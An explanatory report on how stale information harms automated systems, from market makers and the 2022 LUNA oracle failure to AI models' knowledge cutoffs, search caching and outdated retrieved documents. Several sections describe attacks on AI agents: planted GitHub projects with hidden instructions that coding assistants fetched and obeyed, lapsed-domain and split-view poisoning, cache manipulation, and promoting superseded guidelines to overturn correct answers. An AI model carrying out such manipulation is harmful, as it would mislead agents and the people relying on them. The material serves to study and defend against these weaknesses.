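Here θ is the share of potential orders that come from informed traders, s is the half-spread, and A(s) is the average amount by which the price move exceeds s, with the excess counted as zero for smaller moves. Under the normal distribution, making the window four times as long doubles the size of every move, and doubling s then keeps the two sides equal.

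Adadurov and colleagues tested how well this describes real prices. They collected 1.7 million trades made from June to August 2026 in four Ethereum pools that exchange ether, the blockchain's main currency, for a token worth about a dollar. They compared the pools' prices with those on Binance, a much larger and faster exchange.

Traders took advantage of the pools' stale prices. When ether's price had moved by more than 0.1 percent in the previous minute, people who traded in the direction of the move paid 11.1 basis points less than people who traded against it. The Binance price did not move noticeably further in their favour over the next five seconds, so their advantage came from a move that had already happened rather than from predicting the next one.

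Under the normal distribution, shortening the window from twelve seconds to one should reduce the expected price move by 1 − 1/√12, or 71.1 percent. The actual reduction was 84.5 percent, from 1.880 basis points to 0.292.

The difference arises mostly because real prices don't move smoothly. The Binance price didn't change in 73.4 percent of seconds, and when it did change, it typically jumped by about twenty ticks. A one-second window usually contains no jump, so a very short window is safer than the bell curve implies. In the extreme case, where jumps are very rare, a twelve-second window is about twelve times as likely to contain one as a one-second window. The expected loss is then proportional to the window's length, so cutting the window from twelve seconds to one removes eleven twelfths of the loss, or 91.7 percent. Ether's price movements fall between this case and the bell curve.

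Over somewhat longer windows, the square-root rule works better. Ethereum occasionally misses a block for reasons unrelated to the market, which leaves a pool's price exposed for 24 or 36 seconds. Adadurov and colleagues used these missed blocks to estimate that doubling the time since a pool's last update increases the accumulated price move by about 37 percent. The square-root rule predicts 41 percent, which is within the estimate's margin of error.

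Many of the facts an AI agent relies on probably behave more like the rare-jump case than like the price of ether. A supplier may keep the same price list for months and then replace it, and a piece of software is safe until someone discovers a flaw. Checking such facts twice as often should roughly halve the expected loss per deal, whereas under the square-root rule it reduces the loss by only about 29 percent.

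The 84.5 percent figure is the saving per informed order, and it assumes that the number of such orders stays the same. But updating every second also gives informed traders twelve times as many opportunities to trade. In an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers, one-second intervals increased the number of trades exploiting price differences between pools and exchanges by 535 percent. The total saving is therefore likely to be smaller.

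### Choosing customers instead of updating faster

A maker that can't update its prices quickly may be able to refuse customers who seem to know more than it does. This is called screening, and Adadurov and colleagues calculate how much of it would make up for a slow quote. If a maker rejects a fraction η of informed orders, the break-even condition becomes

(1 − θ) × s = θ × (1 − η) × A(s)

For a twelve-second maker to charge the same spread as a one-second maker that accepts everyone, the losses that remain after screening must equal the faster maker's losses. When informed traders are rare, the half-spread is close to zero and A(s) is simply the average size of the price move. The required fraction is then

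η = 1 − 0.292/1.880 = 84.5 percent

This is the same figure as before because it comes from the same ratio. The slow maker's expected loss per informed order is more than six times the fast maker's, so it has to turn away about six out of every seven. That share hardly changes if informed traders make up as much as a quarter of potential orders, and it rises to 90.9 percent if they make up nine tenths.

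That is a demanding standard, even though the calculation assumes a screen that costs nothing and never rejects an ordinary customer. But it also assumes that the screen catches small and large threats equally often, and a maker that could spot the most damaging orders would not need to reject as many. Pools open to everyone can't screen at all, because they must fill every valid order.

The requirement gets even harder to meet as the window lengthens. Under the normal distribution, a maker with a one-hour window would have to reject at least 98 percent of informed orders to match one with a one-second window. An AI agent that leaves offers open for hours would need to recognize almost every counterparty who had checked the market.

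A market maker needs neither speed nor screening when the error is predictable. Adadurov and colleagues show that it can handle a known trend by moving its quotes to where it expects the price to be, without widening the spread. This would have helped the mutual funds, because their Japanese shares tended to follow Wall Street. It would have done little for the ether pools, because after a strong move the Binance price continued in the same direction by only about 0.1 basis points over the next twelve seconds.

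Six of the paper's seven authors work for nuconstruct, a trading-infrastructure firm that may benefit from a finding in favour of faster trading. The paper gives its formulas and assumptions in full, so readers can check the reasoning, but the measurements cover only one pair of tokens over three months.

### When a price feed stops

An automated system can also lose its source of new prices. This happened in May 2022 to two lending protocols, programs that make loans on a blockchain without a person approving each one. A borrower deposits one kind of token as security and borrows another. The program values the deposit using outside prices supplied by a service called an oracle.

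Venus Protocol and Blizz Finance both accepted a token called LUNA and got its price from an oracle service named Chainlink. While LUNA was collapsing, the operators of its blockchain, Terra, halted the chain, and Chainlink then paused its LUNA price feed, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Unexpected oracle data in the wake of Terra blockchain halt*. The market price kept falling, but the two protocols continued to use the last price they had received.

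Venus said in a statement quoted by BeInCrypto that two accounts deposited 230 million LUNA, which the protocol valued at over $24 million, and borrowed about $13.5 million. That is about 10 cents per LUNA, which matches the price Blizz said the feed was still showing. The borrowers had no reason to repay because the tokens they had deposited were worth far less than the loans. In effect, Venus was still offering to buy LUNA at about 6 cents each after the token had become almost worthless. BeInCrypto puts Venus's eventual loss at $11.2 million.

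Blizz lost everything it had available to lend, more than $8.3 million according to The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022), and shut down. Its operators knew what was happening but couldn't stop it in time. Crypto.news' *Terra (LUNA) Fiasco* (2022) quotes a statement in which they blamed a time-lock, a built-in delay before any change to the protocol takes effect. Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol* reports that neither Blizz nor Venus had a failsafe, although someone appears to have raised the alarm beforehand.

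The square-root rule is little help in a case like this because it describes the average loss when a price is equally likely to rise or fall, and everyone could see that LUNA was falling. The losses depended mainly on how much money the protocols had available to lend and how soon someone could pause them.

A stopped feed is also easy to miss, because an unchanged price is usually correct. Even for ether, one of the most heavily traded cryptocurrencies, the price stays the same in nearly three seconds out of four. A program that reads the latest price but not when it arrived can't distinguish a quiet market from a broken feed.

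## What can an attacker do with changes that came after a model's knowledge cutoff?

A language model without search keeps answering from information that predates its knowledge cutoff, like a price feed that has stopped updating. A market maker can cancel a stale quote within milliseconds, but a developer usually leaves a model's outdated beliefs in place until the next model comes out. Anyone with access to the same model can find out what it gets wrong by asking it questions.

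### A cutoff is not a sharp line

Models have incomplete knowledge of the months before their stated cutoff, and they sometimes know about events in the months after it.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well various models predicted each version. A model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the month whose versions it predicts best. For the open model RedPajama, whose training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, the effective cutoff was mid-2019.

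The difference arises because web crawls pick up old copies of pages, such as Wikipedia articles republished on other sites, and the filters that developers use to remove duplicates miss many of them. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. Another model had learned Wikipedia text even though its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site.

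Those models are now old, but Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *FinCutBench* that stated cutoff dates can mislead for current models too. They wrote 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts, such as interest-rate decisions, and assigned each to the month the fact became public. A model's accuracy typically starts high, declines over some months and settles at a low level. The table gives the first month at the low level.

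| Model | Stated cutoff | Accuracy reaches its low level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | March 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None | June 2026 |

The two OpenAI models still knew some facts from after their stated cutoffs. For Gemini and Claude, the measured cutoffs match the stated ones, but the measured date marks the end of the decline in accuracy, so the models become less reliable before it. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy starts to fall in October 2025, eight months before its stated cutoff. The measured date also varies by subject, and the same model reaches its low level in March 2026 on questions about market prices and in August on questions about the economy and policy.

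The early decline probably occurs because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the training data contains less about recent events. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, found a similar pattern in software when they tested models on functions from 29 releases of three popular Python libraries (collections of ready-made code). The models handled unchanged functions about equally well in every release, but did worse on changed functions in newer releases. Closeness to the models' cutoffs did not explain this decline. A single model's knowledge can also be more current for some facts than for others. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small open models on 18 regularly recurring facts and found that their answers did not clearly match any one year.

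Developers also mean different things by a cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats a stated cutoff as a guideline, since developers publish it to warn users that answers about later events may be unreliable. It may cover only the main stage of training, and later stages can add newer information, so only a model's release date firmly limits how recent its training data can be. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it knew of no meeting that year between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of their meeting that month. The model may have guessed, because newspapers in October were already discussing a possible visit.

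Some developers don't state a knowledge cutoff. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, found none for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot. Asking the model for its cutoff is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021 and OpenAI gave it as July 2024, but the model's accuracy dropped on events from September 2023.

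An attacker can ask the model about the one fact they hope to exploit, without needing to know any of these dates. The agent's owner has a harder job, because the agent may rely on thousands of facts and the owner doesn't know which of them an attacker has chosen.

### Old answers and invented answers

A model that hasn't learned of a change can repeat the old answer, make up a new one or admit that it doesn't know. An attacker can easily predict the old answer because it was once true and public, but can use an invented answer only if they can predict that too.

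*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) separated these errors with 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organization or owned a company in a given year. The correct answers came from Wikidata, a public database that records when each person or owner started and finished. Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B coached it from 2020 to 2023, and C has coached it since. The question is who coaches the team in 2026.

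| Model's cutoff | Model's answer | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A, who had already left by the cutoff | Stale recall |
| 2022 | B, who was the coach at the cutoff | Obsolete-current |
| 2022 | Someone who never coached the team | Confabulation |
| 2024 | C, the right answer | Stable-correct |
| 2024 | A or B | Anachronism |

A model that names B holds a stale belief in the strict sense, because its answer was correct when training ended. A model that names A was already out of date at its cutoff, as one would expect if old pages outnumber new ones in its training data. Both errors were common across the six models in the study, which produced 454 cases of stale recall, 396 obsolete-current answers and 2,139 confabulations. The confabulation count is probably too high because it includes any answer that Wikidata doesn't list. The models were also small and got many unchanged facts wrong.

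Elbadry and colleagues found that models were often just as confident when their answers were out of date, so checking a model's confidence did little to catch outdated answers. They scored several existing checks by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen changed fact as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unchanged one. The checks averaged between 0.49 and 0.56, while random guessing would score 0.5. A typical uncertainty threshold missed 55 percent of outdated answers.

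A different detector worked much better. It takes a weighted sum of the model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it begins its answer. After training on some facts, the detector scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on others.

The detector scored 0.91, while a formula based on how often each position had changed hands in the past scored 0.71 on the same questions. This suggests that the detector learned more than that coaches change often and owners rarely. The researchers also asked pairs of models with different cutoffs the same questions about positions that had changed hands between the two dates. The model with the earlier cutoff received the higher suspicion score at least 97.5 percent of the time, which suggests that the detector picks up something about each model's own knowledge. A second detector distinguished stale recall from confabulation, with scores from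 0.89 to 0.99.

It is not clear how far these results extend. All six models are open, have at most 9 billion parameters and have cutoffs no later than June 2024. The detector also needs access to a model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

Larger models may be more likely to decline questions they can't answer. In Pęzik and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95 percent of questions about events after its last drop in accuracy, though GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32 percent. But these questions were direct, and the instructions invited the model to say that it didn't know. When an outdated fact comes up inside a larger task, nothing prompts the model to express doubt. When they asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a given level of lead in factory workers' blood called for action, its answer relied on outdated American standards, with no sign of doubt and no mention that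 the European Union had set a limit at exactly that level in February 2024.

### Denying a true event

On January 3, 2026, the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes *Wired*, which tested the free versions of several chatbots shortly before 9 a.m. New York time that day. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, a search product that advertises real-time answers, also denied the capture. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* notes that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

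The September 2024 cutoff of the model behind ChatGPT only partly explains the wrong answer. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later and got the right answer. There had hardly been time to retrain the model, but this time it had searched the web.

Perplexity's spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", and CJR suggests that the system therefore spent less effort on it. If so, the system may do the least checking on the events that need it most, because a surprising event looks false to a model with old information. Perplexity's answer suggested that any reports of the capture came from misinformation.

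Models' reliance on outdated training data is well documented, but so far people have only argued, not demonstrated, that an adversary could profit from it. Suppose a company's agent vets suppliers, and after its model's knowledge cutoff, a court bans one of them from trading. The supplier's claim to be in good standing matches what the model learned in training, while a competitor's true warning looks like a smear. The supplier can exploit this without forging anything, as long as the agent doesn't look up the ruling.

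### Recommending software with known flaws

When someone finds a security flaw in a software library, a public catalogue lists it under a CVE number, along with the versions it affects. Attackers can read the catalogue and look for programs that still use those versions. This resembles latency arbitrage, since the attacker exploits public information that the victim has been slow to act on.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and asked them to specify the version of each library their code used. Depending on the model, 37 to 56 percent of tasks included at least one version with a known flaw, and most of these versions had flaws rated high or critical in severity. The models tended to choose the same versions. For the numerical library NumPy, 43 percent of the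 ten models' recommendations were for version 1.24.3. One flaw in a commonly chosen version could therefore expose many unrelated programs.

The cutoff explains little of this. Between 72 and 91 percent of the flaws were public before the model's cutoff, and the recommended versions were typically 9 to 31 months older than the cutoff. The models seem to recommend the versions that appear most often in their training data, even when that data also contains a warning about them. A later cutoff would therefore remove only a small part of the risk.

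The researchers used only libraries with at least one recorded flaw, so the rates would be lower for software in general. Six of the ten cutoffs may be unreliable because they came from asking the models. Qwen3.5-397B put its cutoff at January 2026, but Li and colleagues found that its financial knowledge reached its low level in April 2025. The rates also depend on the form of the request. When the researchers asked for a separate list of required libraries, GPT-5.4 gave version numbers for only 6 percent of them. For the rest, an installer would normally fetch the latest version.

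Telling the models to choose safe versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying suitable version numbers from an outside source substantially reduced the exposure. Similarly, Cipollone and colleagues found that telling a model which version of a library to write for didn't improve its code, while supplying the relevant documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Newer models may make a less visible mistake by advising no change to a library that has a known flaw. Sonatype's *Making AI Software Development Safe at Machine Scale* reports that the best models without access to current data still invent about 6 percent of their recommendations and increasingly advise leaving libraries as they are, doing so for roughly one in three. Sonatype sells a product that supplies the missing data, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

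All of this is evidence of exposure to attack. Wang and colleagues measured which versions models recommend, and didn't trace any break-in to a model's advice.

### Names that someone else now owns

The owner of a web domain has to keep renewing it. If the owner stops, anyone can register the domain and receive the visitors who still use the old address.

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described how an attacker could corrupt training data by changing web content after a dataset was compiled, an attack they called split-view poisoning. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and each developer who uses one downloads the contents again. An attacker who buys a lapsed domain on the list controls what developers later download from it. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and the gap between the check, when the list is compiled, and the use, when a developer downloads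 the contents, can last for years. An agent that visits an address its model learned in training has the same weakness, with training as the check and the visit as the use.

Attackers can take over abandoned domains that websites still load code from. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes an analytics service that closed in 2014. Someone later registered its old domain and used it to steal payment-card details from more than 40 online shops whose pages still loaded code from it. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) argues that AI-written code creates similar openings, because a model may refer to an expired domain or a GitHub account that doesn't exist.

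Experiments have confirmed a version of the attack that uses invented names. A GitHub project's address includes its owner's name, but users often give a coding assistant only the project's name. The assistant's model may remember the owner of a project that has been famous for ten years, but it often makes up an owner for a project that appeared after its training. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* that models invented the owner for 92 percent of recent popular projects. Different models often invented the same name, so an attacker could register it and wait for assistants to use it.

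The researchers tested this on real coding assistants, using harmless stand-ins for an attacker's project. The assistants fetched the planted project in 35 to 100 percent of attempts, depending on the assistant, and also carried out instructions hidden inside it in 20 to 65 percent. The hidden instructions are a form of prompt injection, but the attacker never had to send the victim anything, because the assistant fetched the project itself when its model didn't know about recent projects. The researchers informed the affected companies before publishing.

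Later models will probably know the projects in this experiment, most of which date from 2025. They won't know next year's projects, which an attacker will be able to find on GitHub's list of currently popular projects.

There is less evidence on addresses that were genuine when a model learned them and have since changed hands. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) found that widely used models put the addresses of scam sites into code, and says that this threat is already active. But a site may have been a scam from the start, in which case the model's knowledge never went out of date. For now, the argument that attackers can exploit a model's memory of a lapsed domain relies mainly on the attacks against ordinary websites. Such an attack would leave a trace in the domain's registration date, because a domain whose current registration is newer than the model can't still belong to the owner the model learned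 about.

### Does search make the cutoff irrelevant?

If an agent looked up every fact before using it, it would rely little on its model's memory, and the cutoff would hardly matter. The chatbots that got the Maduro question right show that search can work within hours of an event.

But agents don't look up every fact. CJR explains that searching costs money and slows down the answer, so an automated system decides when a question needs it. Companies don't disclose how these systems work, and there seems to be no public figure for how often current agents search before answering. The closest evidence comes from Spira and colleagues' experiment, where the coding assistants had internet access and could have looked up a project's real owner. Even the best-performing assistant fetched the planted project in 7 of 20 attempts.

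Looking everything up is especially hard in programming. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a model may write hundreds of library calls in a single pass and that it checks the documentation only when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge. If an outdated call still runs, no error message reveals the gap.

Elbadry and colleagues compared signals for deciding which questions a system should look up. When the system could check only 20 percent of questions, existing methods based mostly on the model's confidence caught at most 34 percent of the errors caused by outdated facts. A detector that reads the model's hidden states for signs of change caught 66 percent.

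An agent's average search rate would also be a poor guide to its losses to an attacker, because the attacker chooses the questions. If the agent searches before answering 95 percent of questions, an attacker who can use the same agent can try different topics and wordings until they find some of the 5 percent it answers without searching.

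## When does retrieval leave an agent with outdated evidence?

Even an agent that always searches can get an outdated answer, because of retrieval lag. After someone updates a web page, a crawler (a program that collects pages for a search engine) has to visit it, and the search engine has to add the new version to its index. The agent then has to receive that version instead of a stored copy or an older page on the same subject. During a long task, it also has to check again. Each step can add a delay of seconds to more than a week.

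### Crawling and indexing

Crawlers can pick up a new page on a busy site within minutes. *Update on United Airlines story* (Cohen, 2008) gives the timing of one case at Google News. Google's crawler visited the business section of a Florida newspaper, the *Sun-Sentinel*, at 10:17 one evening and found a new link when it returned 19 minutes later. It fetched the article 19 seconds after finding the link, and the first reader arrived from Google News three minutes after that.

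Crawlers can take much longer to find little-known pages. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), researchers published test pages on subjects the web barely covered. Google indexed the more visible ones within 48 hours, but the first evidence that AI companies' crawlers had found any of the pages came ten days after launch. If a small supplier announces a change on a new page, crawlers may take about as long to find it.

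### Stored copies

AI companies keep copies of pages their systems have fetched and use them to answer later questions. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured how long these copies last. They put pages containing random codes on their own web servers, asked a search service about a page, changed the page, and asked again. The servers' logs showed whether the service had fetched the page a second time.

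OpenAI's service relied on its stored copy of a page for about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated answers for a day or more. Even after OpenAI's service downloaded the updated page, about 60 percent of its answers still gave the old version. Chen and colleagues' best guess is that the service answers from its stored copy and uses the download to update that copy for the next question.

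They also asked each service for numbers that only rise, such as the length of the Ethereum blockchain, to tell how old each answer was. On most of these pages, the median lag was close to zero for Google, about an hour for OpenAI, eight hours for xAI and eleven for Anthropic. The delay seems to come from the fetching tool, so a more capable model using the same tool would probably have it too.

How much a lag matters depends on how quickly pages change. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) estimates the half-life of pages retrieved for various kinds of question, meaning the time in which half of them change. If changes occur at a constant rate, the probability that a page with half-life H has changed after a lag of t is

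1 − 2^(−t/H)

The table combines these half-lives with the lags that Chen and colleagues measured.

| Lag | Half-life of 3 hours | Half-life of 15 hours | Half-life of 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 21% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 8 hours | 84% | 31% | 1.4% |
| 11 hours | 92% | 40% | 2.0% |

These percentages overstate the danger because they count any change to a page's main text. Even pages retrieved for "timeless" questions had a half-life of only 22 days, so many of the changes presumably did not affect the facts.

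A publisher that corrects a page can do little about old copies of it. Websites can attach an instruction called Cache-Control, which sets how long others may reuse a copy, but OpenAI's and xAI's services ignored every setting that Chen and colleagues tried. Anthropic's began to follow the strictest setting on the test pages in mid-October 2026, but did not follow it consistently on a public site.

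All three services also used a copy fetched for one customer to answer another. Chen and colleagues did not study attacks, but an adversary might use this sharing to prolong a stale belief. Suppose a builder knows that a regulator will remove his firm from an online register of licensed firms at noon. At 11:55 the builder asks an AI service about the register. If the service has no copy yet, it stores one that still lists the firm, and for the rest of the day it may tell other customers' agents that the firm has a licence. At OpenAI and xAI, repeated questions did not extend a copy's life, so the builder would benefit only until the copy expired.

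The services also cache failures. Anthropic's service kept reporting that a page was broken until the test ended, up to about 11 hours after the page had recovered. An attacker who knocked a warning page offline for a few minutes, and asked the service about it while it was down, might keep it out of other people's answers for much longer.

An agent can often avoid a stored copy. When Chen and colleagues added a random tag to the end of a web address, the services treated it as a new page and fetched it again. Anthropic's developer interface also reports when it fetched each page, and a recent version lets developers require a fresh copy. The researchers found neither feature at OpenAI or xAI. Without a fetch time, an agent may rely on an old page without knowing its age, as the lending programs did when they used LUNA's last price without checking when it had arrived.

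### Old pages in the results

A search engine can have the new page in its index and still rank an old one above it. Rankings depend partly on how many other sites link to a page, and an old page has had longer to collect links. Search engines correct for this by favouring recently updated pages for questions about current events, but the correction doesn't always work.

Outdated answers reach ordinary users. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, organized a test of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in which journalists assessed more than 3,000 answers about the news. According to EBU (2025), 45 percent had at least one significant problem. Twenty percent had major accuracy problems, a figure that includes invented details as well as outdated information. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the German broadcaster DW gives examples of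 outdated answers it found. One named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office, and another named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him.

Such mistakes can come from a model's memory, an old page or a stored copy, and an outsider usually can't tell which. They may be getting less common. ASIS International reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in an earlier BBC study to 37 percent in the EBU round. The fact-checking organization Full Fact has started a series of reports on chatbots and their "confidence problem", beginning with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

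More people are using AI chatbots for news. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10 percent of respondents worldwide did so, up from 7 percent a year earlier. Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) reports that a fifth of British adults use AI tools for news.

### Results kept from earlier in a conversation

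When an agent looks up a price, the result stays in its conversation and looks the same hours later. The agent has to decide whether to rely on the result or check the price again.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested how agents decide whether to reuse an earlier tool result or check again. Their dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations between users and tool-using agents, on topics ranging from published specifications, which rarely change, to share prices. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier result. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long pause before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should check again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases where opinion was clear.

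A model's score is the average of two percentages:

- how often it checked when people wanted it to
- how often it answered directly when people thought that was fine

A model that always checks, never checks, or guesses at random scores 50 percent. Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored just over 55 percent, as expected, since the models had no information about how long the pause had lasted. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65 percent.

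Timestamps mostly made models check more often, whether or not a check was necessary. Models also checked more in longer conversations, which suggests that they use the number of messages to roughly gauge time. If so, an adversary who wants an agent to keep relying on an old result should stay silent. The steel supplier from the opening example might prompt a new price check by asking a string of questions, but not by waiting until late afternoon to reply.

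Cheng and colleagues could read the Qwen3 models' reasoning and found actual timestamps in less than 4 percent of it. Reminding models that time passes had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples clearly helped two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, but few others. Training small open models on part of TicToc produced large gains. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

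Many agents don't need the model to decide when a result is too old. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChronoState* that ordinary code is more reliable for simple expiry checks. The code records when each result arrived and fetches it again once it exceeds a set age. It can also keep the time out of the prompt, since untrusted text there might contradict it. The agent's owner still has to choose a sensible age limit for each kind of fact.

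### How an outdated document changes a correct answer

An old document is often harmful even if the model already knows the current answer, as Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) show in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 cases in which an official position had changed: 100 in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in the policies of online platforms and 60 in software. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision, ending four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

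For each case, the researchers wrote a question and took a short statement of the old position and one of the new position from dated official sources. The test has three steps:

1. Ask the model the question without any document, and keep only the questions it answers correctly.
2. Ask again with the outdated statement in the prompt.
3. Count how many of the correct answers are no longer correct.

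In the mildest version, the prompt gave the statement and its year without telling the models to trust it. On medical questions, this overturned 30 percent of a small Llama model's correct answers and 37 percent of a small Qwen model's. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the figures rose to 66 and 75 percent.

A developer could easily instruct an agent to trust retrieved documents over its memory, since retrieval is meant to make up for a model's outdated memory. This instruction helps protect the agent from errors caused by old training data, but it also makes the agent more likely to believe a retrieved document that is out of date.

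Larger models were not reliably safer. Ahmed and colleagues tested four open models in all four fields, with the instruction to follow the document. The share of correct answers overturned ranged from 17 percent in software to 91 percent in medicine, both for the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model from April 2026, lost 74 of 83 correct answers in medicine, probably with the same instruction. It lost 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

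Ahmed and colleagues also tested 12 models, not including GPT-5.5, on medical knowledge without giving them any documents. The models answered nearly all questions about long-settled changes correctly, but on recent changes their accuracy ranged from 61 percent for the small Qwen model to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

Six open models followed whichever document they got. When it stated the current position instead of an outdated one, they kept all their correct medical answers and corrected 97 to 100 percent of the others. Their errors with outdated documents were therefore not simply a result of handling documents badly.

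Recognizing that a statement was old did not reliably help either. When asked directly, the small Llama model labelled all 87 outdated medical statements as superseded. But in separate prompts that told it to follow the document, it wrongly answered 35 of 53 questions that it could otherwise answer correctly. It also labelled 39 of the 87 current statements as superseded, so its labels were unreliable.

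These rates don't measure how often deployed agents fail. The experiment gave the model a single sentence, while deployed agents may read whole pages with more clues to their age, or see the old and new positions side by side.

### What could someone gain by promoting old documents?

The results from Ahmed and colleagues and from Cheng and colleagues suggest an opportunity for attackers, although neither group studied one. Suppose a company sells a drug that medical guidelines used to recommend but no longer do. The old guideline is genuine, comes from a respected body and is still online. The company links to it from many pages, hoping that agents advising clinics will find it before they find its replacement.

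The company has published nothing false. A fact-checker would find that the document matches the original, and a filter for hidden instructions would remove nothing. The attacker also doesn't have to make the document believable, as they would with a fabricated article, because an official document already has a good reputation. However, the attacker can use only past official positions that happen to favour them.

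The gain depends on how many agents retrieve the document and how many of those change their answer. If promotion leads one agent in ten to retrieve the old guideline, and 30 percent of those agents abandon a correct answer, promotion changes 3 decisions in every 100. The 30 percent comes from Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, but the one in ten is an illustration. How easily someone can push an old document above its replacement is the main unknown in this argument.

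An old document can move a lot of money, as an accident in 2008 showed. In December 2002, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the parent company of United Airlines had filed for bankruptcy. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) describes what happened when the article resurfaced almost six years later.

1. Early on Sunday, September 7, 2008, New York time, a link to the article appeared among the most viewed business stories on the *Sun-Sentinel*'s website. The article had no date of its own, but the page around it showed that day's date. Google's crawler, on the visit that Cohen describes, therefore indexed it as new.
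2. The article went unnoticed for about 33 hours, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. On Monday morning, a reporter for an investment newsletter found it through a routine web search for "bankruptcy 2008", as Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* explains. At 10:53 the reporter sent a summary to Bloomberg's financial terminals.
3. United's shares were trading at $11.85. They began to fall sharply at about 10:57 and reached $3.00 at 11:00, which was 76 percent below Friday's close.
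4. Nasdaq halted trading at about 11:07, by which time the price had recovered to around $8. Trading resumed at 12:30 near $11.25, after United had denied the story, and the shares closed at $10.92, down 11.2 percent.

At its lowest share price, United had lost about $1.2 billion in market value. Shares in four other large American airlines fell by 26 to 32 percent at their worst. Carvalho and colleagues used movements in the stock market, other airline shares and oil to estimate what United's price would have been without the story. The actual price didn't return to that level until the seventh day after the episode, even though everyone could have known within half an hour that the story was old.

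Nasdaq let the trades stand, according to the Los Angeles Times article *United's shares plunge 76% on bogus bankruptcy report* (2008). A trader who bought at $3.00 and sold at $11.25 when trading resumed would have gained $8.25 a share, at the expense of someone who believed the bankruptcy story. A careful reader could have spotted the mistake, because the story mentioned a share price of 97 cents when United was trading at about $12.

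Carvalho and colleagues treat the episode as an accident, and Google said it didn't know why the link had appeared. But someone could attempt the same thing deliberately. A list of most viewed stories depends on clicks, so a few visits at a quiet hour might be enough to put an old article on it. The newsletter's reporter worked roughly as a retrieval agent does, searching for a phrase, taking a date from the page and passing on a summary. An agent that compared the article's share price of 97 cents with the current price would have had good reason not to pass the story on.

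### Dates as a remedy

An obvious remedy is to prefer newer documents. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model sees them. It scored each document as

0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing an earlier position

In a test with one current and two outdated documents per case, ranking documents by accurate dates as well as similarity had a limited effect. Compared with ranking by similarity alone, it cut by 4.6 to 10 percentage points the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned. For GPT-4o on legal questions, the share fell from 70 to 61 percent, so most of the problem remained. In a simpler, idealized test, a rule that relied on recency eliminated the errors.

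Both results depend on correct dates. The re-ranker helped little or not at all when dates were missing, and when they were wrong it never selected the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates. It would probably have treated the United article as current, because the page's date made a story from 2002 look new.

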